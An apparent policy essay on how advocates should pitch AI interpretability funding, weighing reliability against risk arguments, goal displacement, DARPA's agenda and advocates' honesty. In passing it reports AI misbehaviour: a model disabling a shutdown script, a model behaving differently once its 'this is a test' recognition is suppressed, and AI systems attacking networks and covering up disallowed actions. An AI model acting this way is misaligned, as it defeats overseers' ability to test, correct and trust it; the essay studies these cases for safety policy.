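I think AE Studio's account deserves some weight, because officials are the right audience and people who have sat in those meetings know things that researchers don't. But it has the usual weakness of a salesperson's account. AE Studio didn't describe trying different pitches with different offices, so a staff member's friendliness might have been due to the argument, the presenter's manner or a prior interest in AI. An office can also be friendly in a meeting without committing to anything. AE Studio reported how offices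 received its ideas, but it couldn't point to an appropriation that followed from them.

Campaigners who take the opposite approach and warn about the danger directly have had successes too. A three-person team at ControlAI, a British group, warned members of Parliament about extinction and got more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to support AI safety measures publicly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports that officials respond well when people state the danger plainly. Like AE Studio, neither had a comparison group, and ControlAI's results in Britain's Parliament may not carry over to a Republican Congress.

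The successes show that some politicians will listen to the risk argument, but not whether they would fund research because of it. A public statement of concern commits a politician to little, and ControlAI was mostly seeking support for rules, which is harder to get from someone who thinks rules are the problem.

### Risk arguments in late 2026

Most of the advice to avoid talking about risk dates from early 2025, shortly after Vance's speech in Paris. Attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

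This counts against the idea that the public can't engage with extinction at all. Trippenbach and colleagues had supported that idea with search data showing that hardly anyone looked up "AI extinction" in ChatGPT's first three years. Their experiment and the British trial both came before the surge, and nobody seems to have repeated either one since. Extinction might therefore score higher now, or people might know more about it and still find job losses more compelling.

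In October 2026, a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. They may think so because they worry about jobs, electricity bills or their children's use of chatbots, so the poll doesn't show support for the risk argument. But if the public hears the adoption argument, voters who already think AI is moving too fast may not welcome research promoted as a way to help it spread faster.

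Public opinion also doesn't automatically affect research budgets. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Americans broadly favored strong AI regulation in 2025 but ranked AI low among the country's problems, which let officials and industry decide most AI policy. A few months of public attention may not change that, especially if news coverage shifts to other topics.

The government's own language changed too. By October the Department of Energy was announcing research on "Super Intelligence", and GovSignals' page for AI Forge listed CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In early 2025, an advocate might have avoided that term for fear of sounding like science fiction. Officials now use it themselves, mostly with enthusiasm, so an advocate can at least ask what the government plans to do if such a system doesn't behave as intended, without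 first arguing that anyone is trying to build one.

The case for leaving risk out looks weaker than it did in early 2025, while the case for mentioning adoption to a defence official is still reasonable. Nobody has measured how the order of the two arguments affects policymakers. An advocacy group with a few dozen meetings planned could toss a coin before each one to decide whether to start with risk or reliability, then record whether the office did anything the group asked for. The sample would be small, but it would be the first made up of policymakers.

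## Whether research funded for reliability drifts toward product debugging

An office that funds interpretability to make AI systems more reliable will reasonably want to see reliability improve, but that expectation may change the research. Sociologists call this danger goal displacement, in which an organization comes to serve a means or a measurable substitute instead of its original purpose.

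In a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, Robert Merton described how officials learn rules that serve some purpose, and in time keeping the rules becomes the purpose. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, and officials ruled that he had broken it by going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

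Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes another way an organisation can drift from its purpose. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and managed land in the American South, needed local allies, so it let the region's agricultural colleges run much of its farm programme. The colleges and their supporters in farming disliked public ownership of land, and the agency retreated from its policy of keeping a protective strip around its reservoirs. An advocate who promotes safety research as reliability research similarly risks giving up part of the research's original purpose to win support.

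Interpretability research would start to drift toward product debugging when the funder chose a measure of success to match its stated reason for funding the work. IFP's proposed grand challenge, with its military product profiles, would do this openly. Researchers would then propose projects that score well on the measure, and their laboratories would hire people good at such projects. When the budget came up for renewal, the programme's manager would highlight the results that users had noticed.

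System B, the invented product, fails visibly in 0.1% of tasks and does covert harm in 0.001%. Halving the covert harm would do far more good than halving the visible failures, but customers would see no change. A team that halved the visible failures could show its results, so it could win the funding even if nobody had stopped caring about safety.

A measure can also mislead when the goal is safety. In the Federation of American Scientists memo, a hoped-for use of interpretability was helping models unlearn dangerous or secret information. Researchers often judge unlearning by whether the model does worse on a test of hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at individual neurons in models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead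 of removing it, so a buyer who checked only the test score would wrongly think it was gone.

### What DARPA wants to understand

AI Forge is a good place to look for this drift because the government justified it as a way to increase adoption and has published a detailed agenda. In the agenda, from June 2026, DARPA sets the goal of "operational interpretability" and asks researchers to measure it with "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks". So the adoption rationale has already shaped how DARPA wants interpretability measured. The five interpretability challenges serve mixed purposes.

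| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Who benefits most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal interpretability | Tests of which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress | Operators and safety advocates |
| Failures in long tasks | Root causes, worked out without access to the model's internals | Operators |
| Automated explanations | Explanations suited to each user's role, with continuous checks on their accuracy | Operators |
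| AI agents | A way to trace how an agent sets goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory | Operators and safety advocates |
| Scientific discovery | Ways to judge AI research that goes beyond human expertise | Scientists |

The most basic challenge is the causal one, which is to identify the mechanism that produced a decision. An auditor who knows the mechanism can ask whether the developers intended the model to have it. DARPA mainly wants this knowledge so that operators can predict and debug what a system does, but the same tool would serve both purposes.

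The challenge on long tasks is oddly placed under interpretability, since researchers can't use the model's internals. The work would help someone reconstruct an incident like the one with Claude Mythos 5. But it starts from a failure that somebody has noticed, and if a model covered its tracks, nobody might notice the failure.

On automated explanations, DARPA warns that "helpful explanations" must not become "a vector for deception". In context, this warning is at least as much about operators believing an automated tool's fluent but wrong explanations as it is about scheming models. A method for checking explanations would be useful in either case.

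The challenge on agents comes closest to what safety advocates want. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its intended behavior, interpretability tools should help researchers form testable hypotheses about the cause, perhaps tracing it to a particular training process. Anthropic did much the same after its own incidents. But here too, the investigation begins after something has visibly gone wrong.

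The one on scientific discovery has the least to do with explaining a model. It is still relevant to safety, because people who supervise a very capable system will also have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

None of the five asks for a way to find a hidden goal in a model that has so far behaved well. One would expect this gap if the agenda had been based on operators' needs.

However, DARPA discusses misalignment at some length in the same document, under AI control. It wants researchers to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which something a model learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation, and to build secure enclosures for agents in case they suffer from "internal misalignment". It also asks for evaluations that probe for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, not only average performance. System B's customers would have needed that kind of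 evaluation, and an agency that cared only about visible errors would be unlikely to have asked for it.

So the programme as a whole still addresses misalignment, but mostly through plans to contain it or test for it, while the interpretability projects help operators understand failures. Advocates who care about safety by any method can be fairly content with this, but those who campaigned for interpretability because it might expose a model's hidden aims got less of what they wanted.

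The agenda is only a starting point, so it can't show drift, but comparing it with DARPA's later versions will show whether the passages on misalignment survive. The list of winning projects, once it exists, will be better evidence, because a broad challenge could fund either misalignment research or product debugging.

### Why the laboratories changed course

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have already moved toward more practical work. If their employers pushed them to do so, that would be a bad sign for research funded on the promise of better products.

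*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team changed its approach. The team says its main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to turn out well. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own, and most existing techniques struggled with the long, complicated behavior of newer models.

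The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations while using few features. The scores improved, but the team acknowledges that it learned little from them about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned much more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests, in which a simple probe did better than the autoencoders.

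This is also goal displacement, though customers played no part in it. The researchers wanted to understand models, but they chose a proxy metric for understanding and spent months improving the metric.

The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should indicate progress on a problem with future ones. Neel Nanda began a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognized the staged blackmail scenario as fake. The model had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted the pattern for "this is a test" from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing just one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

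A product manager would have been happy with 0%. The researchers were pragmatic about their methods, but they chose the problem because of the risk.

The scientific results are a better explanation than commercial pressure. The tasks Google's researchers describe include extracting hidden goals and detecting lies, and a company steering its researchers toward products would probably have chosen other tasks. Google may well prefer research with practical results, though, and its employees wouldn't necessarily disclose any pressure.

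*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still objects to the change. It argues that pure research is a slow bet that understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance, and that a team that judges its work by a chosen measure may give up on that bet. The DeepMind team acknowledges a related danger. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team proposes to keep checking whether the proxy task still tracks the real goal, but this works only if the people checking care about that goal.

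At Anthropic, the causes are harder to separate. Lindsey gives scientific reasons for the team's new priorities, such as the worry that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI has reported the same problem and found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Someone has to investigate these incidents and explain their causes to the public. A company whose product has broken into somebody's network needs that explanation for commercial reasons, and safety advocates want it too.

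Anthropic's researchers still study basic questions. In a companion piece to their study of unlearning, Shone and Dunlap argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. If the new priorities hurt any research, it will be projects that need much longer than 18 months.

Goodfire sells interpretability, so its case is different. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, described one of the company's projects. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the model's broader improvements. This is product debugging, but the same kind of work could also show why a model had learned to cheat.

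In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organizations working inside the company. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire's main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

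Demand for Goodfire's help seems to have come from a safety failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, as The Information reports in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. So customers will pay for safety research when a failure is serious enough and they know about it, as with these breaches. System B's leaks would be serious enough, but the customer wouldn't know about them.

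In these cases, no promise of reliability visibly pulled a safety team toward product work. But the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic could choose tasks with future dangers in mind, while a university laboratory with an AI Forge grant has to meet DARPA's benchmarks, whatever its researchers' own priorities.

### What safety research can learn from bugs

A good reply to the worry about drift is that debugging real products can supply ground truth, which safety research badly lacks. Researchers need this independent knowledge of the right answer to test an interpretability tool. In auditing experiments, they get it by planting an aim in a model, but planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones. A bug in a commercial model arises without being planted. If a tool traces the bug to certain training examples, the developer can remove them, retrain the model and see whether the bug disappears.

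The DeepMind team has a similar preference. It holds work on tiny models and planted behavior to a higher standard, because the results may be quirks of an artificial setup. It considers deception and cheating by deployed models much more useful to study.

One of the team's own investigations shows how close debugging can be to safety research. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting where it could disable a script that would shut it down. It sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They had resolved a worrying question about self-preservation with an ordinary fix to the instructions,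 without needing to examine the model's internals.

Debugging also trains people. Someone who has spent two years tracing faults in commercial models can move to a safety team and start work quickly. The DeepMind team's change of research topic makes this more plausible.

But real bugs provide ground truth only about faults that somebody noticed. Even then, a developer may know that a model misreported its test results without knowing whether it was lying or mistaken. The DeepMind team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone research on lie detectors until someone finds better natural examples of deception. So debugging can show which tools work on ordinary faults, but researchers can only hope that the same tools work on hidden aims.

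### How much drift an advocate can afford

Suppose an advocate could raise $100 million by talking about reliability or $20 million by talking about risk (these numbers and the ones below are invented). If 80% of the smaller sum serves safety, it buys $16 million of safety research. The larger sum buys more only if over 16% of it serves safety:

break-even share = ($20 million × 80%) ÷ $100 million = 16%

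That threshold is low. If DARPA spent equally on its five interpretability challenges, the one on agents would get 20% of the money. The agenda would meet the threshold even if only the agents challenge served safety, as long as all the work on that challenge did.

But the share of reliability spending that serves safety may fall over time. Suppose both programmes spend their money evenly over ten years. The reliability programme starts at 40% and loses a quarter of that share each year as work on users' complaints displaces safety work, while the risk programme stays at 80%.

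| Year | Share of reliability money serving safety | Total safety spending so far, reliability money | Total safety spending so far, risk money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 22.5% | $9.3 million | $4.8 million |
| 5 | 12.7% | $12.2 million | $8.0 million |
| 9 | 4.0% | $14.8 million | $14.4 million |
| 10 | 3.0% | $15.1 million | $16.0 million |

From the fifth year on, the reliability programme produces less safety research each year than the risk programme, but its cumulative total stays ahead until the tenth year. An advocate who expects dangerous models within three years should therefore take the larger reliability funding, which will have paid for nearly twice as much safety research by then. An advocate who thinks the problem will take decades should worry much more about drift.

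The result depends on how much of this research companies would have funded anyway. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests they will pay for some of it. If they would have funded half of the safety-relevant work in the reliability programme, the programme's real contribution starts at 20%, and it falls behind in the third year.

Other assumptions favor reliability funding. Research funded because of risk can also drift, as the DeepMind team's year with sparse autoencoders shows, so 80% may be too high. If the appeal to reliability is twice as likely to succeed, the break-even share drops to 8%.

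### Ways to protect the safety share

The simplest protection against drift is for the funder to reserve part of the money for research on hidden aims. Reserving 20% of the $100 million would keep the programme above the break-even share even if the rest all went to product debugging.

But a reserved fund needs a definition of what qualifies, and applicants are good at describing their existing work in a funder's preferred terms. If the definition is just "safety", much product debugging will qualify. The reserved share could also become a ceiling on safety funding if officials reject safety projects in other programs because safety has its own fund. And advocates who left risk out of their case for interpretability will find it awkward to ask for such a fund.

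A funder can avoid some arguments about definitions by setting challenges to find a model's hidden aims and paying the teams that succeed. The blind trial that Amodei described is a template. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from March 2025, one team in the trial had no sparse autoencoder features but had the training data and could sample freely from the model. It exposed the hidden objective by writing the start of the model's answer in a way that led the model to write down what it should avoid mentioning. The team that could only query the model from outside failed.

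The contest would need to include some models with nothing planted in them and penalize false alarms, or teams could do well by reporting a planted aim in every model. The organizers would also have to keep inventing new ways to hide an aim, or the teams that had best learned the organizers' habits would win. Even a well-run contest would test tools only on planted aims.

Testing for concealed behavior is a safeguard that fits the adoption argument unusually well. IFP has proposed prizes for American open-source models that are shown to be reliable in real use, which includes positive proof that they contain no backdoors. An official who wants protection from a Chinese backdoor can fund a contest to find hidden behavior without taking a view on misalignment. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that NIST could start on standard measures of interpretability, though it says this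 may be premature. Those measures could include a test for concealed behavior alongside any measures of explanations for users.

Independent reviewers could check each year how the money was spent. OpenAI's outside assessments show how hard it is to make reviewers independent. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is one of the four organizations involved, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. It takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and the unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

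A public research programme could offer better terms than these, at least for unclassified work. It could pay reviewers from a separate budget, let them read losing proposals as well as winning ones, and publish their estimate of the share that served safety. Reviewers who saw only funded projects couldn't tell what the selection process had turned away. Even with the losing proposals, they wouldn't see the projects that researchers never proposed because they didn't fit the call for proposals.

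## Honesty and credibility when advocates lead with a secondary reason

If an advocate promotes interpretability as a way to make AI models more reliable, and later asks for money to search them for hidden aims, an official may wonder whether the advocate was sincere about reliability.

Whether the official has a real complaint depends on what the advocate did. An advocate whose main worry is deceptive models is lying if they tell the official that they have no interest in the debate about AI risk. They can also mislead the official using only true statements. If they expect the research to produce mostly evidence for slowing AI down, but talk only about how it will help the army use AI sooner, they give the official a false idea of what the funding is likely to produce.

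Choosing among reasons you believe is much more innocent than giving reasons you don't. Someone who wants a bicycle lane may talk to the health committee about exercise and to the transport committee about traffic, and nobody ends up believing anything false.

### Whether the argument survives disclosure

One useful test is whether the argument would still persuade the audience if they learned the speaker's main reason. The cyclist may mostly want a quicker ride to work, but the exercise is just as healthy, so the health committee has no reason to change its mind. Some safety advocates, however, think companies are already adopting AI too fast. If one of them promises an official faster adoption while hoping it won't happen, the argument fails the test, because the official would learn that the advocate doesn't want the promise to come true.

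The test should be whether the main reason would give a fair-minded listener grounds to reconsider, because a prejudiced listener's rejection doesn't show that a proposal was dishonest. In 2025, for example, some Republicans took "AI safety" to mean left-wing social policy, and they might have dropped a sound proposal as soon as they learned who was behind it.

An advocate's main motive often matters to officials because it helps predict what the advocate will do later. Suppose a researcher with a defence grant finds signs of a hidden aim in a model the army wants to use. A researcher who cares mainly about competitiveness will probably try to fix the model quickly, while one who cares mainly about risk may also publish the finding and call for a delay. An official would want to know about that possibility before signing the grant.

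Amodei passes the test easily. His essay first gives the reasons based on risk and also discusses adoption and Anthropic's commercial hopes, so he has little left to disclose. He even mentions that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights, a reason he chooses not to argue for.

A month earlier, Amodei had talked about the commercial side of interpretability rather differently. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, the host said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing and asked for examples to the contrary. Amodei's first example was interpretability, which he said had "no commercial value" for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and for which such value was only just becoming a distant prospect. He said Anthropic had funded the work anyway because understanding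 models is a public good, and had published all of it.

These statements are compatible, since research can have no commercial value for four years and then become useful. But in March Amodei cited the lack of commercial value as evidence of good intentions, and in April he cited a possible commercial advantage to motivate competitors. Someone who had heard only the March statement might have felt a little foolish on reading the April one.

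The Federation of American Scientists memo is harder to judge because a reader can't tell what its author's main reason was. The author calls interpretability "a subfield of AI safety" but gives scheming models only half a sentence. A note at the end discloses that an AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellow wrote the memo during a six-month, part-time programme. That suggests an interest in safety, but it doesn't show that the author cares about safety more than American leadership. Even if they do, that doesn't affect whether the memo's points about outdated facts, leaked secrets and jailbreaks are sound. An official who reads only an assistant's one-page summary probably won't see the note.

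### Two versions of one essay

AE Studio's clean-energy and military-grade essays are nearly the same text. Both include the ten papers, the three recommendations and the line about real risks. These are the main differences between *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, on LessWrong, and the version on AE Studio's own site:

| Subject | LessWrong | Company site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power | The F-16 fighter |
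| Conservatives | "them" | "us conservatives" |
| Who can offer lawmakers a better vision | "The alignment community" | "We" |
| Appeal of alignment research | Market advantages that don't depend on caring about existential risk | Economic advantages, "not just an abstract moral high-ground" |
| A global pause in AI development | A footnote says it may eventually become plausible | No such footnote |
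| Superintelligent systems | A footnote says methods like these are very unlikely to be enough | No such footnote |

Most of these differences are harmless. Readers probably wouldn't feel cheated to learn that a writer compared alignment to a fighter jet for one audience and to solar panels for another. Changing "them" to "us" looks worse, but the company's version has a single named author, Judd Rosenblatt, and "us" is accurate if he is a conservative.

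The difference in the footnotes matters more. Both versions quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, comparing a halt in AI development to ordering the tides to stop, but only the LessWrong version adds that AE Studio thinks the political mood could change enough to make a pause plausible. A Republican staff member who discovered this later might reasonably ask what else the company expects.

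Without the caveat about superintelligence, a lawmaker who reads that advanced AI poses real risks and that alignment research pays for itself could easily conclude that funding the listed methods will take care of the risks. AE Studio told LessWrong readers in a footnote that it won't. The company may have dropped the footnote only to shorten or simplify the essay, but lawmakers need the caveat more than LessWrong readers do, most of whom already know it. Both versions also advise people who talk to conservatives against "avoiding hard truths".

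### Authors with something to gain

The same test applies to financial interests. Bau and colleagues' first recommendation is to fund initiatives like Bau's own National Deep Inference Fabric. Their biographies disclose this interest, and that two of them co-founded Goodfire and Transluce. An official reading the document can take these interests into account. But the document lets the government reuse its contents without attribution, and people reading a government plan that copied a sentence from it would not see the biographies.

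Anthropic invests in interpretability startups, as Amodei says in his essay, so it could profit if other people took his advice. In a footnote to *Making a conservative case for alignment*, written shortly after the 2024 election, AE Studio's staff say they were at first reluctant to lobby for neglected alignment research because their company does that research. They then received feedback to be more direct about it, and were glad they followed it.

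These interests aren't evidence of insincerity, because people tend to work on things they believe in. But they matter more for the adoption argument than for many others, because a company that says its kind of research will make AI reliable is partly describing its own product. An official would be wise to ask someone who doesn't sell it.

### Soares's case for candour

Nate Soares opposes most of this indirectness. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) sets out his view, and Soares restated it more carefully in the comments on LessWrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

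1. Many people who fear superintelligence talk to officials about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because they expect it to be more palatable.
2. Officials are often more willing to hear about the real fear than these people think.
3. People who mention the real fear as if they were ashamed of it get a worse reception, so their failures say little about how plain speech would do.
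4. Talking about something milder uses up the meeting, confuses officials about what the problem is and makes the speaker seem evasive.

Soares concludes that people should plainly name the danger they believe in. The adoption argument is even further from that danger than a warning about bioweapons is, because it isn't about a danger at all.

For premise 2, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares's other evidence is the response to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the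 book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

Soares admits that the evidence is filtered. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately weren't willing to do so publicly. Still, advocates often discuss research budgets in private, where officials like them seem quite willing to talk about extinction, although praising a book takes less commitment than funding a programme.

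A commenter on Soares's post replied that the dinner shows which worries go over well, not how people should express them. The commenter also thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that the dinner took place in late 2024 and that congressional staff had already been surprisingly receptive in the summer of 2023. But if the commenter was right, candour should have become easier since then, because AI has improved a great deal.

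Premise 3 is plausible but hard to test, because any failure of frank speech might be explained by the speaker having seemed ashamed. In another reply, a commenter said that people who have never considered a claim, or who disagree with it, may feel insulted if the speaker treats it as obvious. The commenter advised stating the worry plainly but making clear which parts a listener might reasonably doubt. Soares agreed that it usually helps to consider what the other person believes, and said nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

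Some people also sound hesitant because they are unsure. One commenter, who was less certain of disaster than Soares, said they couldn't honestly tell officials that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because a badly planned stop could make things worse. Their candid opinion is more complicated than Soares's and probably harder for a busy official to remember.

Soares's example for premise 4 is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks people who feared that everyone would die looked odd asking for annual reports, and that "people can often tell when you're being fishy". A friend who helped write the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have passed, and Soares concedes that the outcome fits both explanations.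 A request for interpretability research is less likely to look fishy, because someone who fears deceptive models would naturally want tools for looking inside them, though the stated reason would still seem odd.

One commenter, who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, reported trying the indirect approach and giving it up. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to accept the extinction argument later, just as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. But when the organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright didn't get much attention either. Recruiting the public is different from persuading an official to pay for research, so this is only weak evidence against the adoption argument.

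Soares also warns that indirect talk uses up credibility that a speaker will need later. The size of that cost depends on how often the advocate will deal with the same office. Suppose an advocate who gives both reasons succeeds with 30% of requests. One who hides the main reason succeeds with 40% until the office finds out, and with 10% after that (all these numbers are invented). If *q* is the chance that the secret survives from one request to the next, the second advocate's expected number of successes in *n* requests is:

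0.1 × *n* + 0.3 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹)

An advocate who is open about the main reason can expect 1.5 successes in five requests. Hiding it does better only if the chance of discovery between requests is below about 20%, or about 9% with ten requests. Discovery is fairly easy when both versions of an essay are online. So an advocate who hopes to work with an office for years has much more to lose by hiding the main reason than one who visits once.

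Soares's position allows for the adoption argument. In a footnote, he suggests telling a senator what you believe, offering to discuss the reasons, and meanwhile working together "in areas where our interests overlap". Reliability could be one of those areas, as long as the advocate has already said what the danger is.

### Not pretending to be a conservative

AE Studio's advice in *Making a conservative case for alignment* is closer to Soares's than the two 2025 essays suggest. AE Studio tells people who approach Republicans to build real relationships around shared values instead of "feigning allegiance", and it wants more "genuine conservatives" to explain AI to lawmakers.

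Few people in the field could follow that advice. In a 2024 AE Studio survey, more than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists surveyed didn't identify as conservative. A liberal researcher can still be honest with a Republican office by saying that their politics differ but that they think the office has its own reasons to care.

The staff say that explaining how little anyone knows about models' internals, and how models improve as they get bigger, consistently led lawmakers to realize that AI was a big deal. They also brought up security failures at AI companies and Chinese theft of technology. Opacity was apparently a cause for alarm in these meetings, as it is in the risk argument, though the staff also stressed that America needed alignment to compete. By February 2025, their written arguments led with competitiveness. AE Studio now says on its website that it presents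 alignment to Congress, the White House and defence agencies as "a national asset".

### When useful reasons backfire

People sometimes cite research on workplace diversity as a warning against instrumental reasons, which value something for what it produces. *The business case for diversity backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2022) compares two reasons a company can give for wanting a diverse staff. The business case is that diversity improves performance, and the fairness case is that it is the right thing to do.

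In five experiments with about 2,500 participants in total, LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and technology, and African American students all expected to feel less at home in a company that made the business case for diversity, and so were less interested in joining it. Georgeac told Time that the fairness case did about half as much harm, and that the best approach may be to state the commitment without giving a reason.

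This effect is no reason to expect senators to be put off by the adoption argument. Georgeac and Rattan attribute it to people's fear that others will judge them by stereotypes about their group. The business case is about how useful the job seekers themselves are, whereas the adoption argument isn't about the senator.

Interpretability researchers may be the nearest equivalent to the job seekers. *Disentangling the nuances of diversity ideologies*, a review, lists less appeal as an employer among the downsides of the business case for diversity. Similarly, someone who took up interpretability to prevent a catastrophe might not want to join a programme that values the work as a means to American dominance. So the adoption argument might raise money but put off some of the researchers who would use it to look for hidden aims, though nobody seems to have tested this.

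*Happy Talk*, a management paper, cites more encouraging evidence that telling employees diversity is valuable often reduces discrimination and increases support for diversity programmes. But critics discussed in *When good for business is not good enough* worry that a cost-benefit argument can justify discrimination against minorities. A similar worry applies to interpretability, because an official who supports it only for its usefulness has no reason to keep funding it once cheaper tests do the same job.

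### Promising too much

Sincere advocates can still lose credibility by promising too much. Bau and colleagues write that with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". They reason that people can always open up an AI system and inspect its calculations, which they couldn't do with a smarter human opponent. But being able to inspect the calculations doesn't mean anyone can understand them. The phrase "with the right tools" also makes the claim impossible to refute, since its supporters can blame any failure on the tools.

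Elsewhere in the document, the same researchers say that the techniques are at an early stage and that interpretability will take years more innovation than training AI does. These caveats give a careful reader a fairer picture, but an official is more likely to remember the slogan.

Amodei distinguishes Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 from his own forecast that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI between 2030 and 2035. The forecast may still come true. But the goal looks far off, given how often Anthropic's AI auditor failed, and an official who took the goal for a promise may be disappointed.

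The Federation of American Scientists memo is more cautious. Its author admits that research may not produce the results people want, cites sceptics and says a strong safety strategy needs much more than interpretability. These caveats probably make the memo less exciting to read, but they give an official less to hold against the author in three years.

The adoption argument is especially vulnerable to disappointing results because officials can count errors within a year or two of paying for the research. Warnings about catastrophe usually take longer to check, but advocates can exaggerate those too. Someone who says superintelligence could kill everyone within three years will find it harder to get meetings in the fourth year, even if they sincerely believed the warning.

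### Different organizations, different arguments

One reply is that no single organization has to make every argument, so each can sincerely make its own. A company that builds interpretability tools can talk about reliability, a think tank that works on defence can talk about backdoors, and MIRI can talk about extinction. A commenter on Soares's post made a similar point about individuals, saying that blunt talk might be good advice for Soares, because it suits his personality, but not for everyone in politics.

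This resolves the concern about honesty as long as the speakers believe the reasons they give. It works less well if a donor who cares only about extinction pays a think tank to write about competitiveness. The think tank's staff may be sincere, but officials would probably want to know why the donor chose that think tank, so it should say who paid.

Outsiders may also not see the organizations as separate. AE Studio wrote on LessWrong about "the alignment community" as a single group. Soares gave advice on SB 1047 to friends who helped draft it. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites both Bau and colleagues and the Institute for Progress. Nothing is wrong with any of these connections, but a hostile journalist could easily present them as a network.

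In the comments under Soares's post, one person urged advocates to call the people who build advanced AI evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to the Nazi comparisons that followed and said radicals often hurt the causes they support. If the public sees AI safety advocates as one movement, a group that has used the adoption argument to appeal to AI companies may have to answer for that comment.

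A request for research money may look moderate next to a demand to halt AI development, but an opponent can also quote that demand as proof that the research is a first step toward a halt. A group that has only talked about competitiveness will find the quotation much harder to explain than one that has already told officials it worries about misalignment. The second group can answer that it never hid this worry and that the research is worth funding anyway.

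## Effects on later rules based on risk

Many safety advocates want research funding now and, later, binding government rules for AI developers based on the harm their systems could do. A government that has spent years funding interpretability to speed up AI adoption may have documented little that would justify such rules.

Set out as an argument, the worry goes like this:

1. The public reason for a programme defines the problem that officials think they are solving.
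2. If the problem is slow adoption, wide adoption solves it.
3. Dangers that don't slow adoption have no place in the programme's record.
4. Anyone who later proposes binding rules about those dangers therefore starts without support.

System B's covert leaks are a danger of this kind, because customers kept buying the product.

### How well the steps hold

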